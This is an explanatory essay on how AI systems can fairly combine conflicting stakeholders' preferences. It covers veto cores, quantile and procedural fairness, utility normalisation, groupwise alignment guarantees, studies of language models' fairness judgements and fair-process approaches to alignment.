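Richer data only partly help with this comparison. Choices between lotteries show how strongly someone prefers one thing to another relative to her other preferences, but they don't separate this from her attitude to risk, as *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) explains. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference from how often people choose one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that nearly everyone would reject both an answer with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice, so the model treats the two corrections as equally important. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with unlimited comparisons from just two annotators, no algorithm can always recover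 the average of their reward functions.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing groups' satisfaction by using only each party's ranking of policies. Voting rules do the same with a short list of candidates, but a system with 243 situations and six actions has 6²⁴³ policies even without randomness. The researchers therefore measure the volume of a set of policies instead of counting the policies in it.

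They describe a policy by its visit frequencies. For each situation s and action a, d(s,a) is the fraction of the time, over the long run, that the system is in situation s and takes action a. These fractions cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and the system must leave each situation as often as it enters it. All these conditions are linear, so the possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Party i's utility is also linear:

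Jᵢ(π) = the sum of d(s,a) × Rᵢ(s,a) over all situations and actions.

The policies that a party likes less than π therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. The party's rank for π is the fraction of the polytope's volume on that side. A rank of 0.8 means the party would prefer π to a randomly chosen policy 80 per cent of the time. Doubling the party's reward function, or adding a constant to it, does not move the cut.

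If the forum's moderator treats all cases as the same kind of situation, its policies form a triangle. At each corner one group wins every case, and at each point inside the groups split the cases. A given group's share of the cases is t or less in a fraction 1 − (1 − t)² of the triangle's area, so a group that wins half the cases ranks that policy above three-quarters of all policies.

### The proportional veto core

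Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981 for elections with a fixed list of candidates. The idea is that x per cent of the people should be able to veto x per cent of the options. In Alamdari and colleagues' version, a coalition S of the n parties blocks a policy if all its members prefer some set of policies with a volume of at least

1 − |S|/n + ε

of the whole, where ε is a small margin. The core contains every policy that no coalition blocks.

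The members must all prefer the same set of candidates. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that if each member may count a different set, every candidate can be vetoed. If one voter ranks three candidates a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, each voter alone can veto the other's favourite, and together they can veto b.

Alamdari and colleagues find a policy in the core with an elimination algorithm taken from work on federated learning. The parties take turns removing the policies they like least, each removing slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. The system then picks the remaining policy with the highest total utility. No coalition can block this policy. If one did, the policies that its members don't all prefer to the chosen one would have less volume than the members remove between them, so at least one member must have removed a policy they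 all prefer. But she removes her least favourite policies first, so she would already have removed the chosen policy, and the system could not have picked it.

On the forum, with each person as a party, the ten can veto any split that gives them less than about half a case, the 30 any that gives them less than 1.6 cases, and the 60 any that gives them less than 3.7. The 6/3/1 and 4/3/3 splits are both in the core, while 8/1/1 and the equal split are not. The core contains many splits, and the algorithm's result depends on the order of the turns. If the 60 go last and the ten go first, the result is about 7.7/1.7/0.5. With the order reversed, it is about 3.7/3.2/3.2.

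### Quantile fairness

Babichenko and colleagues introduced quantile fairness in work on indivisible items. A policy is q-quantile fair if every party ranks it above at least a fraction q of all policies. The max-quantile rule selects a policy with the highest possible q. It resembles maximin but uses ranks instead of utilities. It gives each of the forum's three groups 3⅓ cases, whatever their sizes.

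Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always reaches q = 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. According to a 1960 inequality by Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid in d dimensions leaves at least

(d/(d + 1))ᵈ ≥ 1/e

of the volume on each side. Every party's ranking divides the polytope with such a cut, so every party ranks the centroid above at least 1/e of the policies. The number of parties makes no difference.

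In general, the best possible guarantee is that every party ranks the chosen policy above about 1/e (37 per cent) of the alternatives. Suppose there are many parties and equally many actions, and each party objects to a different action. Every policy must take some action at least as often as an even split would, and the party that objects to that action ranks the policy above at most about 1/e of the alternatives. In Alamdari and colleagues' example, each party instead wants a different action, but under their definition everyone would then rank an even split above about 63 per cent of policies. Their argument works if the rewards in the example are changed to penalties.

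The guarantee is modest, since most parties would hope to do better than the 37th percentile. The centroid also doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. To find a better policy, the algorithm tries different values of q. For each value, it computes the utility each party needs to reach that rank, then uses a linear program to check whether one policy can give every party at least the utility it needs.

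### Guarding five warehouses

In the warehouse simulation, an unattended site moves from normal to risky, and from risky to an incident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 at each step. Each agent who cares about a site receives a penalty of between 100 and 250 for an incident there, multiplied by that agent's scale factor. Alamdari and colleagues drew the scale factors at random between 0.25 and the number of agents. One agent's penalties could therefore be 20 times another's with five agents, and 40 times with ten.

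The researchers tested two arrangements and averaged the results of each over ten random instances. In the first, five agents each cared about a different warehouse. In the second, ten agents each cared about a random subset of the warehouses. They sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate ranks.

The six rules compared include a utilitarian rule, which maximises total return, and an egalitarian rule, which is leximin. Under the approval rules, an agent approves any policy that it ranks above 80 or 90 per cent of the others, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The Borda rule chooses the policy with the best average rank across agents.

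The researchers scored the results on normalised returns, where 0 is each agent's worst possible return and 1 is its best. The Gini index is the average gap between two agents' returns divided by twice the average return, so 0 means perfect equality. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the agents' returns.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
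|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both arrangements, although with ten agents Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare.

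The egalitarian rule, leximin, did poorly, but it maximised the lowest raw return, while the scores come from normalised returns, which remove the agents' scale factors. Since all the rewards are penalties, the agents with the largest scale factors usually had the lowest raw returns, so maximising the lowest return gave those agents priority. If the researchers had given leximin the normalised returns, it would by definition have left the worst-off agent at least as well off on that measure as any other rule. The experiment shows that leximin is sensitive to scale, which is a real problem when nobody knows the scales, but not that it is unfair when utilities are normalised.

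The test also treats the scale factors as noise, but if one party really lost 20 times as much from an incident, there would be a good case for guarding its warehouse more closely.

### Listing an action twice

Ranks remove the dependence on scale but make the outcome depend on how the designer describes the available actions. In a simple example, not taken from Alamdari and colleagues, there is one situation, and one agent wants posts removed while the other wants them left up. If the only two actions are removing a post and leaving it up, policies differ only in the fraction v of posts they remove. The first agent prefers a given policy to a fraction v of all policies, and the second prefers it to a fraction 1 − v. The max-quantile rule chooses the policy that makes these fractions equal, which removes half the posts.

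Now let the designer list two ways to remove a post, with and without a notice to its author, between which both agents are indifferent. The policies form a triangle, and two of its three corners are removals. The first agent's rank for removing a fraction v of posts is now v², and the second's is 1 − v². They are equal when

v² = 1/2, so v ≈ 0.71.

The split has moved from 50/50 to 71/29 in the first agent's favour, although neither agent's wishes have changed. If there were ten ways to remove a post, the split would be 93/7. The elimination algorithm for the veto core gives the same results, apart from its small margin.

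The core also depends on the number of situations. Suppose the forum's designer treats its ten cases as ten different situations, each arising equally often. In a random policy, a group's gains and losses tend to even out over the ten cases, so very few policies give any group only one case. The group of ten people can now veto any policy that gives it less than about 2.4 cases, so 6/3/1 is no longer in the core.

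In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. One of these conditions, which volume rules break, is that society's choice between two options should not depend on people's views of other options. Amartya Sen and others concluded that rankings contain too little information for satisfactory social choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider comparing people's well-being the most promising way around Arrow's result.

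### Choosing the yardstick

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, reply in effect that a rule should sometimes respond to duplicates. Procaccia co-wrote both this paper and *Policy Aggregation*. The later paper applies the veto core to the Habermas machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground. Suppose a language model produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. A voting rule that ignores duplicates treats the 99 as one option, so the insult wins. Under the veto core, even a small minority can block the insult, because the model so rarely produces one.

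Veto power then depends on the distribution the statements come from, which Chooi and colleagues call a yardstick. They acknowledge that voters must broadly accept it. The choice of distribution can decide the outcome. They prove that if voters are split evenly between two statements, and the distribution makes one slightly more common, only that one is in the core.

The researchers tested the idea with 100 people simulated by a language model, who ranked 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each voting rule used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers then measured how much extra margin the chosen statement needed to be in the core for the whole population. Statements chosen by a rule designed for the veto core needed less than 0.001 on average. Those chosen by the Habermas machine's rule needed about ten times as much, and choosing the statement with the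 most first places did worse than choosing at random. Since the measure and the winning rule both come from the veto core, the main finding is that small samples were enough.

In these experiments, the researchers picked a person at random, then generated a statement from that person's point of view. A similar approach would deal with duplicates in the removal example by giving each agent's preferred action half the weight, however many versions of it there were. But this measure gives people equal influence by design, so it settles part of the question of fairness in advance.

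Procaccia and colleagues show that near-identical answers can also distort an ordinary RLHF reward function, and they propose giving such answers less weight. A designer could likewise give similar actions less weight, but would have to decide which differences matter. This is easy for warehouse inspections, because inspecting site 2 is clearly different from inspecting site 4. It is much harder for a chatbot's answers, because almost all of them have close variants.

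Chooi and colleagues also suggest scaling each person's utilities to the same total, then weighting options by how much people value them on that scale. This weighting requires utilities, although the veto core was supposed to need only rankings.

### What normalisation loses

Normalisation can also be used directly, usually by setting each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, then either applying leximin or adding up the scores. Economists call the adding-up rule relative utilitarianism, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* lists several sets of axioms that support it. This approach also works on the polytope, since *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) shows how to compute the best policy for various welfare criteria from the same visit frequencies when the parties' costs are known.

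Some normalisation of this kind is often unavoidable. *MPO* calls it crucial for maximin training. If one group's reward function scores every answer lower than another group's does, the lower-scoring group always sets the minimum and the other has no influence. Normalising also removes the simplest way to cheat. Without it, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out, someone who reports the highest utilities for everything would get everything. Subtler lies still work, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation is immune to lying if it produces efficient outcomes and isn't a dictatorship.

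Unlike volume, the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change when the designer lists an action twice, but it can change when the designer adds a different option, even one that nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Arrow. Suppose one group gains 1 if a post comes down, another gains 1 if it stays up, and each gets 0 otherwise. The totals tie. Now suppose the moderator can also close the forum, which is worth −3 to the first group and 0 to the second. The first group's range is now 4, so its rescaled score for leaving the post up is 0.75 instead of 0. The total is 1.75 for leaving it up and 1 for removing it, although nobody wants the forum closed.

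A more serious problem is that normalisation treats a mild wish and a vital need alike. Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a shared building. One group finds a cooler setting slightly more comfortable, while the other includes people whom the cold could make seriously ill. If there are only two settings, each group's preferred setting scores 1 for that group and the other scores 0. The totals tie, and leximin with a lottery picks the dangerous setting half the time. The max-quantile rule does the same, because ranks contain no information about what is at stake.

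*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for a different method, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance across the options. According to its abstract, this most plausibly gives everyone an "equal say". An equal say is a reasonable aim when people disagree about how to decorate a lobby, but in the heating example the second group's complaint is that the two groups should not have one.

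### Asking how much it matters

A developer can try to measure stakes directly. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The annotators reported that this took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing an answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new examples with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on simple choices.

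These data are useful for showing what matters more to a given annotator, but they don't compare annotators. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, so someone who cares intensely about everything ends up on the same scale as someone who hardly cares. Without that division, the amounts would partly reflect wealth, because a rich person can offer more for a trivial improvement. Whitfill and Slocum also state that they aim to serve one preference, the developer's, and not to combine the preferences of many people.

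In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) ask when different people's utilities can share a unit. If everyone's utility rises by t whenever they receive t more of some good, that good provides the unit. They extend this to "virtual" goods, which are consistent ways of changing an outcome by a measured amount. For people who maximise expected utility, they show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit.

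Their result makes the choice of unit explicit, but they accept that when several units are possible, the choice must be settled on economic or moral grounds. They make no claim about how satisfied anyone feels. A shared unit fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant, so it allows gains and losses to be compared but cannot identify the worst-off group. It is therefore more useful for maximising total utility than for applying leximin.

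For the traffic lights, minutes of waiting are an obvious unit of comparison, and the engineers can argue openly about whether a bus passenger's minute should count double. A dispute about what a forum may publish has no such unit, but a designer usually knows something about the stakes, for instance that a threat of violence does more harm than a rude joke. That is enough to give priority to cases involving safety, even if nobody can say how many rude jokes equal one threat. In the remaining cases, the designer has no evidence that one group has more at stake than another, so normalising utilities discards much less information about the stakes.

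## Who is owed a share, how large, and of what?

A designer who could compare everyone's satisfaction exactly would still have to decide who has a claim. The moderation example starts with three given groups of 60, 30 and 10 people, and assumes that the members of each group agree. In practice, designers often work with ready-made groups, such as countries, age brackets or company departments, whose members disagree among themselves.

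### Groups whose members disagree

Suppose a company has two teams of three people and one licence for each of three AI tools, A, B and C. Each licence covers only one team. In each team, one member wants A and B, another wants B and C, and the third wants A and C. One team will get at most one tool. If it gets only A, the member who wanted B and C gets nothing she wants, while the other team has both. She would envy the other team even if it gave up one of those two tools.

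So no division of the three tools can satisfy everyone, even under envy-freeness up to one good, a lenient test that ignores one item in the other group's bundle. *Democratic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Segal-Halevi and Suksompong, 2017) cites an earlier proof by Suksompong that this can happen with two groups of three people.

An alternative, called democratic fairness, is to satisfy a fraction of each group. With two groups of any size, some division always passes the lenient test, which disregards one item, for at least half the members of each group. No method can guarantee more than half, even if the test disregards ten items. With k groups, the guaranteed fraction falls to 1/k, using a test that disregards two items.

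A weaker guarantee can cover more people. If members value items separately, a method for two groups can give at least 7/9 of each group's members something they value as much as their third-favourite item. For the fourth-favourite item, the fraction rises to 15/17. The groups take turns picking an item, and each group's members vote on each pick. Members who lose early votes get more weight in later ones.

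Conflicts inside groups matter less when there is a lot to divide. Manurangsi and Suksompong modelled equal-sized groups of people whose values were drawn at random. If the items outnumber the people by a sufficiently large logarithmic factor, an envy-free division probably exists, and giving each item to the group that values it most in total will probably produce one. With fewer items than people, an envy-free division is unlikely to exist. For two groups of 20 people sharing 30 items, the chance is at most 1 in 1,024. The model assumes that members of a group are no more alike than strangers, which is rarely true of real groups.

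A promise to half of each group also doesn't specify which half benefits. If an AI developer asks each country's government what the country wants, the same minority within a country may lose every time. The proportional voting rules described earlier avoid this by protecting every like-minded set of people, without needing a list of groups.

### Splitting a group to win more turns

Giving every group an equal share gives groups a reason to split. Suppose the forum's moderator lets each registered group decide an equal number of cases, so the 60, the 30 and the 10 get 3⅓ each. If the 30 then register as two groups of 15, all still wanting warning labels, each of the four groups gets 2½ cases and the 30 decide five in total.

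This brings no advantage if leximin is applied to satisfaction instead of turns. Every warning label satisfies both halves, so they don't need separate cases, and the highest possible minimum is still 3⅓ cases for everyone.

| Rule | Cases for the 30 as one group | Cases for the 30 as two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal turns for each group | 3⅓ | 5 |
| Nash welfare, each group as one party | 3⅓ | 5 |
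| Total utility, each group as one party | any number (all splits tie) | 10 |
| Leximin with a lottery | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |
| Nash welfare over persons | 3 | 3 |

Leximin's protection depends on the two halves admitting that they want the same thing. If one half claims to accept only yellow labels and the other only red ones, leximin also gives each half 2½ cases.

If every group splits as far as it can, each person becomes a group of one, and equal turns produce the 6/3/1 split. Until then, equal turns favour the groups that organise fastest. Counting people from the start removes that advantage, but also removes the extra protection that equal turns give small groups.

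### Groups that overlap

People also belong to several groups at once. A 70-year-old woman who works from home may belong to three groups that a developer wants to serve well, but she can receive only one answer to a question. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would be impractical, because ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a method that trains one policy for all the groups. The method keeps a lottery over possible answers for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries. Each person in the training sample compares two answers once, and the method then updates the lotteries of all her groups.

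The benchmark for group k is W*ₖ, the average utility its members would get from the single lottery that is best for them as a group. Wₖ is the average utility they get from the trained policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every named group simultaneously has

Wₖ ≥ (2/β) × [W*ₖ × (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1) − εₖ].

The error term is

εₖ = 8√(RH / Tpₖ) + 8RH / Tpₖ, where H = τ + Λ + ln(2K/δ)
and Λ is the larger of 1 and ln[K(1 + ½ ln(T + 1))].

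T is the number of comparisons, K the number of groups, and pₖ the fraction of users in group k. With m possible answers, R is m(m − 1)/2 if the method compares random pairs, and m − 1 if it concentrates on answers that the current policy is likely to give. The positive number τ limits how far any lottery, including the benchmark, may differ from a starting lottery. The guarantee assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to a Bradley–Terry model, in which a higher β means they more reliably pick the answer they value more.

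With unlimited data, εₖ is zero, and each group is guaranteed at least 92 per cent of its benchmark if β is 1, 48 per cent if β is 4, and 20 per cent if β is 10. The guarantee weakens as choices become more reliable because they then reveal less about how strongly people feel.

For example, suppose that β = 4 and that 17 per cent of a group value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 83 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every comparison splits evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes A from the others. Yet A gives the group an average utility of 0.17, while each other answer gives 0.083, or 49 per cent as much. Brodkey and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no method can guarantee a better percentage in general when group membership reveals nothing about preferences.

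Groups of like-minded people get a stronger guarantee. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the limit τ permits always giving it, the guarantee approaches the full benchmark as the data grow. This covers stakeholder groups, defined as people who want roughly the same behaviour, but fits demographic groups less well.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. With six answers, six groups, τ = 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, a million comparisons leave an error εₖ of about 0.18 for a group that makes up a tenth of users, even with the more efficient sampling. If β is 1, this error lowers the guaranteed utility by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

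In two experiments, the method did much better than the guarantee with far fewer comparisons. One used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on such things as age, expertise and working from home. In the other, a language model posed as 16 invented personas to rate six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The table shows the worst-served group's distortion, which is its benchmark divided by what it got, so lower is better.

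| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| All options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that learned a single lottery for everyone served the worst-off group less well than picking a coffee at random did. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, and they describe both studies as exploratory.

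The guarantee gives groups little reason to split. Adding a group barely affects the others, because the number of groups, K, affects the error only through logarithms, while each half of a split group has a smaller pₖ and so a larger error. But the guarantee relies on the system being able to give different users different answers. If a moderator must either delete a post or leave it up for everyone, two opposed groups cannot both come close to their benchmarks.

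### Equal weight or weight by stakes

Once the groups are settled, the designer must decide how much each claim counts. A voting rule is anonymous if it ignores who holds which preference, so that everyone counts equally. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that this is the right requirement for AI systems. Anonymity rules out giving more consideration to people whom a system affects more, though they may deserve it. A system that ignores everybody also satisfies anonymity.

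In Bachmann and colleagues' example of a university chatbot, eight of the ten stakeholders are educational institutions. If all ten count equally, the institutions have 80 per cent of the weight and the parents' associations have 10 per cent. The students who ask the questions are not on the list, although they may have the most at stake. Bachmann and colleagues define stakeholders as everyone affected, which would include the students.

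They would prefer a requirement that gives every stakeholder meaningful influence. As a first step, they suggest participation, which means nobody should get a worse outcome by stating her preferences. A developer could test this by running the system on many inputs with and without one stakeholder's preferences, then counting how often including them made that stakeholder worse off. A system that ignores everybody would also pass this test, so participation alone does not guarantee meaningful influence.

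The best argument for equal weights is that nobody has to judge whose stakes are higher. Groups have a reason to exaggerate their stakes, and whoever assesses their claims gains power over the outcome. This argument is weaker when outsiders can see who is exposed to harm. The designer of a 100-member forum doesn't need to measure anyone's feelings to know that a post insulting ten members by name affects those ten more than the other 90.

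Weights can also vary from case to case. Suppose three of the forum's ten cases involve insults to the group of ten, and the moderator decides each case by a weighted lottery. In those three cases, each of the ten counts nine times as much as anyone else, which gives the group a 50 per cent chance. In the other seven, everyone counts equally and the group has a 10 per cent chance. On average, the group wins 1.5 cases about insults and 0.7 others, or 2.2 in total. A fixed extra weight that produced the same total would give it a 22 per cent chance in every case, so it would win an average of only 0.66 cases about insults. Varying the weights therefore helps the group much more in the cases about insults to it, while the other groups win as many cases overall as they would under the fixed weight.

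Bachmann and colleagues suggest a deliberative council, which could decide how much weight each group gets and so stop developers from overriding people's wishes with technical arguments. They do not count the developer as a stakeholder, because it already controls the system. The council itself would need a rule for allocating seats. Allocating them in proportion to stakes would presuppose the answer that the council is supposed to find. Choosing members at random from the population would give everyone an equal chance of a seat. Equality seems easier to defend at that stage, because the council would not yet have decided whether anyone should count for more.

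### A share of decisions or a share of satisfaction

Two people can be equally satisfied even if only one ever gets her first choice. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, give the example of two children who both like the front seat of a car best, the back-right seat second and the back-left least. One always sits in the back-right seat, while the other alternates between the front and the back-left. Their average satisfaction may be the same, but Caiata and colleagues think the child who never sits in front lacks equal representation, however good her second choice is.

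They study a multi-agent bandit, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and each of N agents receives her own reward from it. An agent's utility is her average reward. Her decision share is the probability that the system picks one of her favourite options. A policy sets the probability of picking each option, and it is procedurally fair if one can divide its total probability into N equal parts and assign each agent a part that goes entirely to her favourite options.

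Procedural fairness is provably equivalent to requiring that, for every set of agents, the policy picks some member's favourite at least as often as the set's share of the population. It is therefore a strict form of group proportionality, defined by people's first choices. On the forum, only 6/3/1 satisfies it.

The difference between decision share and utility also affects the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition could improve on with its proportional share of power. Caiata and colleagues define two versions. A policy P is in the outcome core if no coalition S has another policy Q such that

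(|S|/N) × Uᵢ(Q) ≥ Uᵢ(P) for every member i, with at least one strict inequality.

The procedural core replaces agent i's utility, Uᵢ, with her decision share. Any policy that maximises the product of decision shares is in the procedural core, and every policy in that core is procedurally fair.

A policy that maximises ordinary Nash welfare, the product of utilities, can fall outside the procedural core. Caiata and colleagues prove this with two agents and two options.

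| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's reward | 1 | 0.99 |
| Agent 2's reward | 0 | 1 |

If the system picks option 2 with probability p, the product of utilities is

(1 − p + 0.99p) × p = p − 0.01p².

This rises until p = 1, so maximising Nash welfare means always picking option 2. Agent 1 then has a utility of 0.99 but a decision share of zero. She is half the population, and with half the power she could have a decision share of one half, so she blocks the policy under the procedural definition. She does not block it under the outcome definition, because half the power would give her a utility of only 0.5.

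The procedurally fair policy picks each option half the time. Agent 1's utility rises from 0.99 to 0.995, and agent 2's falls from 1 to 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept losses like this in exchange for representation, which they consider valuable in itself. But a rule that halves one person's utility to give another an option she barely prefers is hard to recommend to the people subject to it.

For the psychological part of their case, they retell a story from Lind and Tyler's work on procedural justice about a woman who left traffic court angry after the judge dismissed her ticket without hearing her evidence. The story supports giving people a hearing, but it does not show that they want a fixed fraction of decisions to go their way, since a court can hear someone fully and still rule against her.

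Small preferences are also hard to detect. The system has to learn each agent's favourite options from noisy rewards, and the proven limit on how long this takes grows quickly as the gap between the best and second-best options shrinks. With the settings Caiata and colleagues used in one experiment, making the gap ten times smaller multiplies the part of the limit that depends on it by about 700. The system would therefore put most of its effort into the distinctions that matter least to anyone's utility.

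To see what a procedurally fair rule gives up in practice, they compared six rules on 7,776 artificial problems with two to ten agents and two to ten options. They also used 50 crowd workers' rankings of four alternatives, valuing first to fourth choices at 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1. The procedural score is the largest fraction of the policy's probability that can be assigned to agents' favourites, with at most 1/N for each of the N agents. The forum's 8/1/1 split would score 0.8. Each cell gives the result for the artificial problems first and the result for the crowd workers second.

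| Rule | Procedural score | Equality score | Total-utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| Least inequality | 0.67 / 0.74 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Maximum total utility | 0.78 / 0.38 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maximin | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.80 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Generalised Gini (more weight for the worse-off) | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.80 |

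Procedural fairness reduced total utility by an average of 3 per cent in the artificial problems and 10 per cent with the crowd workers. In the two-agent example the reduction is 25 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to the worst cases. The equality score also understates inequality, because it squares the gaps between agents. Two agents with utilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would score 0.91 even if perfect equality were possible. None of the scores measures how well off the worst-off agent is.

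On the forum, it makes no difference whether the shares are of decisions or of satisfaction, because a member gains 1 from her favourite option and 0 from any other. The choice matters when people like their second choice nearly as much as their first, as they may with many of a chatbot's answers.

### What people judge fair

One way to choose between these standards is to ask people. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, use answers from a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe in which people chose the fairest way to divide a few items. Equality of utilities predicted what people considered fair, often better than envy-freeness did.

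These standards can conflict, as one of Hosseini and Khanna's illustrations shows.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Giving item 3 to the first person and item 1 to the second leaves each with 35. This is equal, but the first person would rather have item 1. Giving item 1 to the first person and item 2 to the second leaves them with 45 and 40. Both are better off and neither envies the other, but their shares are no longer equal.

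Hosseini and Khanna gave the 2007 problems to four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' apparent values depended on the form of the task. The models rarely proposed an equal division unless it was also envy-free, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equal divisions when they had to pick from a list.

Han and colleagues found a similar effect in people. In their audit, they gave 150 people and several language models the same problems about pirates dividing treasure, with each participant playing one pirate. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable, while others said whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping the share as judging it fair.

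| | Judged the share acceptable | Declined to swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

The difference for people is large, but the two questions measure slightly different things, because someone can think her share is fair and still take a better one.

People and models accepted envy-free divisions most often. When a share met only a weaker standard, such as envy-freeness up to one good, people accepted it about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. The models took more than 80 per cent of the available swaps that benefited both sides, whereas people took fewer than half. Some people made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. A developer who asks a language model whether users would accept a division may therefore get a stricter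 answer than the users would give.

Both studies concern goods that people own separately, such as the pirates' bundles, which can be swapped. Forum members under one moderation policy have nothing to swap, so the findings on envy apply only where each group has its own version of an AI system. The researchers also scored everyone's values on a common scale, which makes equality easy to check. Groups that disagree about what a forum should publish have no such scale, so a preference for equal utilities gives little guidance about how many cases each group should win.

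The audit's participants came mostly from the United States and Canada, and its problems left out need, merit and past disadvantage, the usual reasons for giving some people more weight. Both studies also covered only who received what, not whether someone would give up a good outcome for a larger say in the decision. They therefore cannot settle whether an AI system's users would rather have a share of influence or a share of satisfaction.

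## Can a moral disagreement be settled by dividing?

The proposals so far treat a moderator's decision in a group's favour as something the group has received. This is natural for a group that prefers long posts to short ones, but less so for the ten forum members who want posts left alone, if they consider removal wrongful censorship. Some philosophers therefore think that giving each group a share of the decisions is the wrong response to moral disagreement. They want people with conflicting values to look for principles they can all accept.

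### Appetites and moral views

Alice likes Italian food and lives with someone who likes Indian. If they eat Italian half the time, she gets what she wants on those nights and can regard the arrangement as fair, with nothing left to object to. But suppose Ruth thinks removing posts is censorship, and the moderator removes seven posts out of ten. She objects to each removal as much as she would if it were the only one, just as someone who thinks lying is wrong objects to every lie.

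Ruth's view is also not about her own satisfaction. Alice would have no reason to ask for Italian food if she lost her taste for it, but the removals would be just as wrong by Ruth's present standards if she stopped minding about censorship. A utility number for Ruth measures how closely an outcome matches her view, which may have little to do with how much good it does her.

Ruth still thinks seven wrongful removals are better than ten, so she would vote for a rule that gives her group a share over one that gives it nothing. But a fair division is supposed to give each party a reason to accept the result, and this one only gives Ruth a reason to prefer it to something worse.

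### Principles from a fair process

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the main task in aligning AI is to find principles for it that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, not to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everybody by evidence and reasoning, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who reject it.

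He also gives reasons not to rely on preferences, which most fair division criteria take as their input. People sometimes want things that harm them. Some want to control how others live, or to see them fail. People who have had few opportunities may have learnt to want little, a point he takes from Amartya Sen. This last problem is serious for leximin, because a group used to harassment may say it is content with weak protection, and leximin would then direct help to groups that expect more.

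Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for a principle that people already endorse for different reasons, as when some defend human rights on religious grounds and others because those rights reduce suffering. The second is to ask what people would choose behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own social position or moral beliefs. The third is to have people debate principles and vote on them.

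Gabriel and Keeling develop this approach in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that two common aims for AI systems, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties. They also argue that these aims don't show why the people a system affects should accept what it does, although those people are owed a justification in a society with many moral views. They propose that AI systems should instead follow principles that result from fair processes. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), such principles would set out the scope of each party's claims and could vary with the practice and local customs. For example, they might let a user decide what her assistant shows her but not what it publishes about her neighbour.

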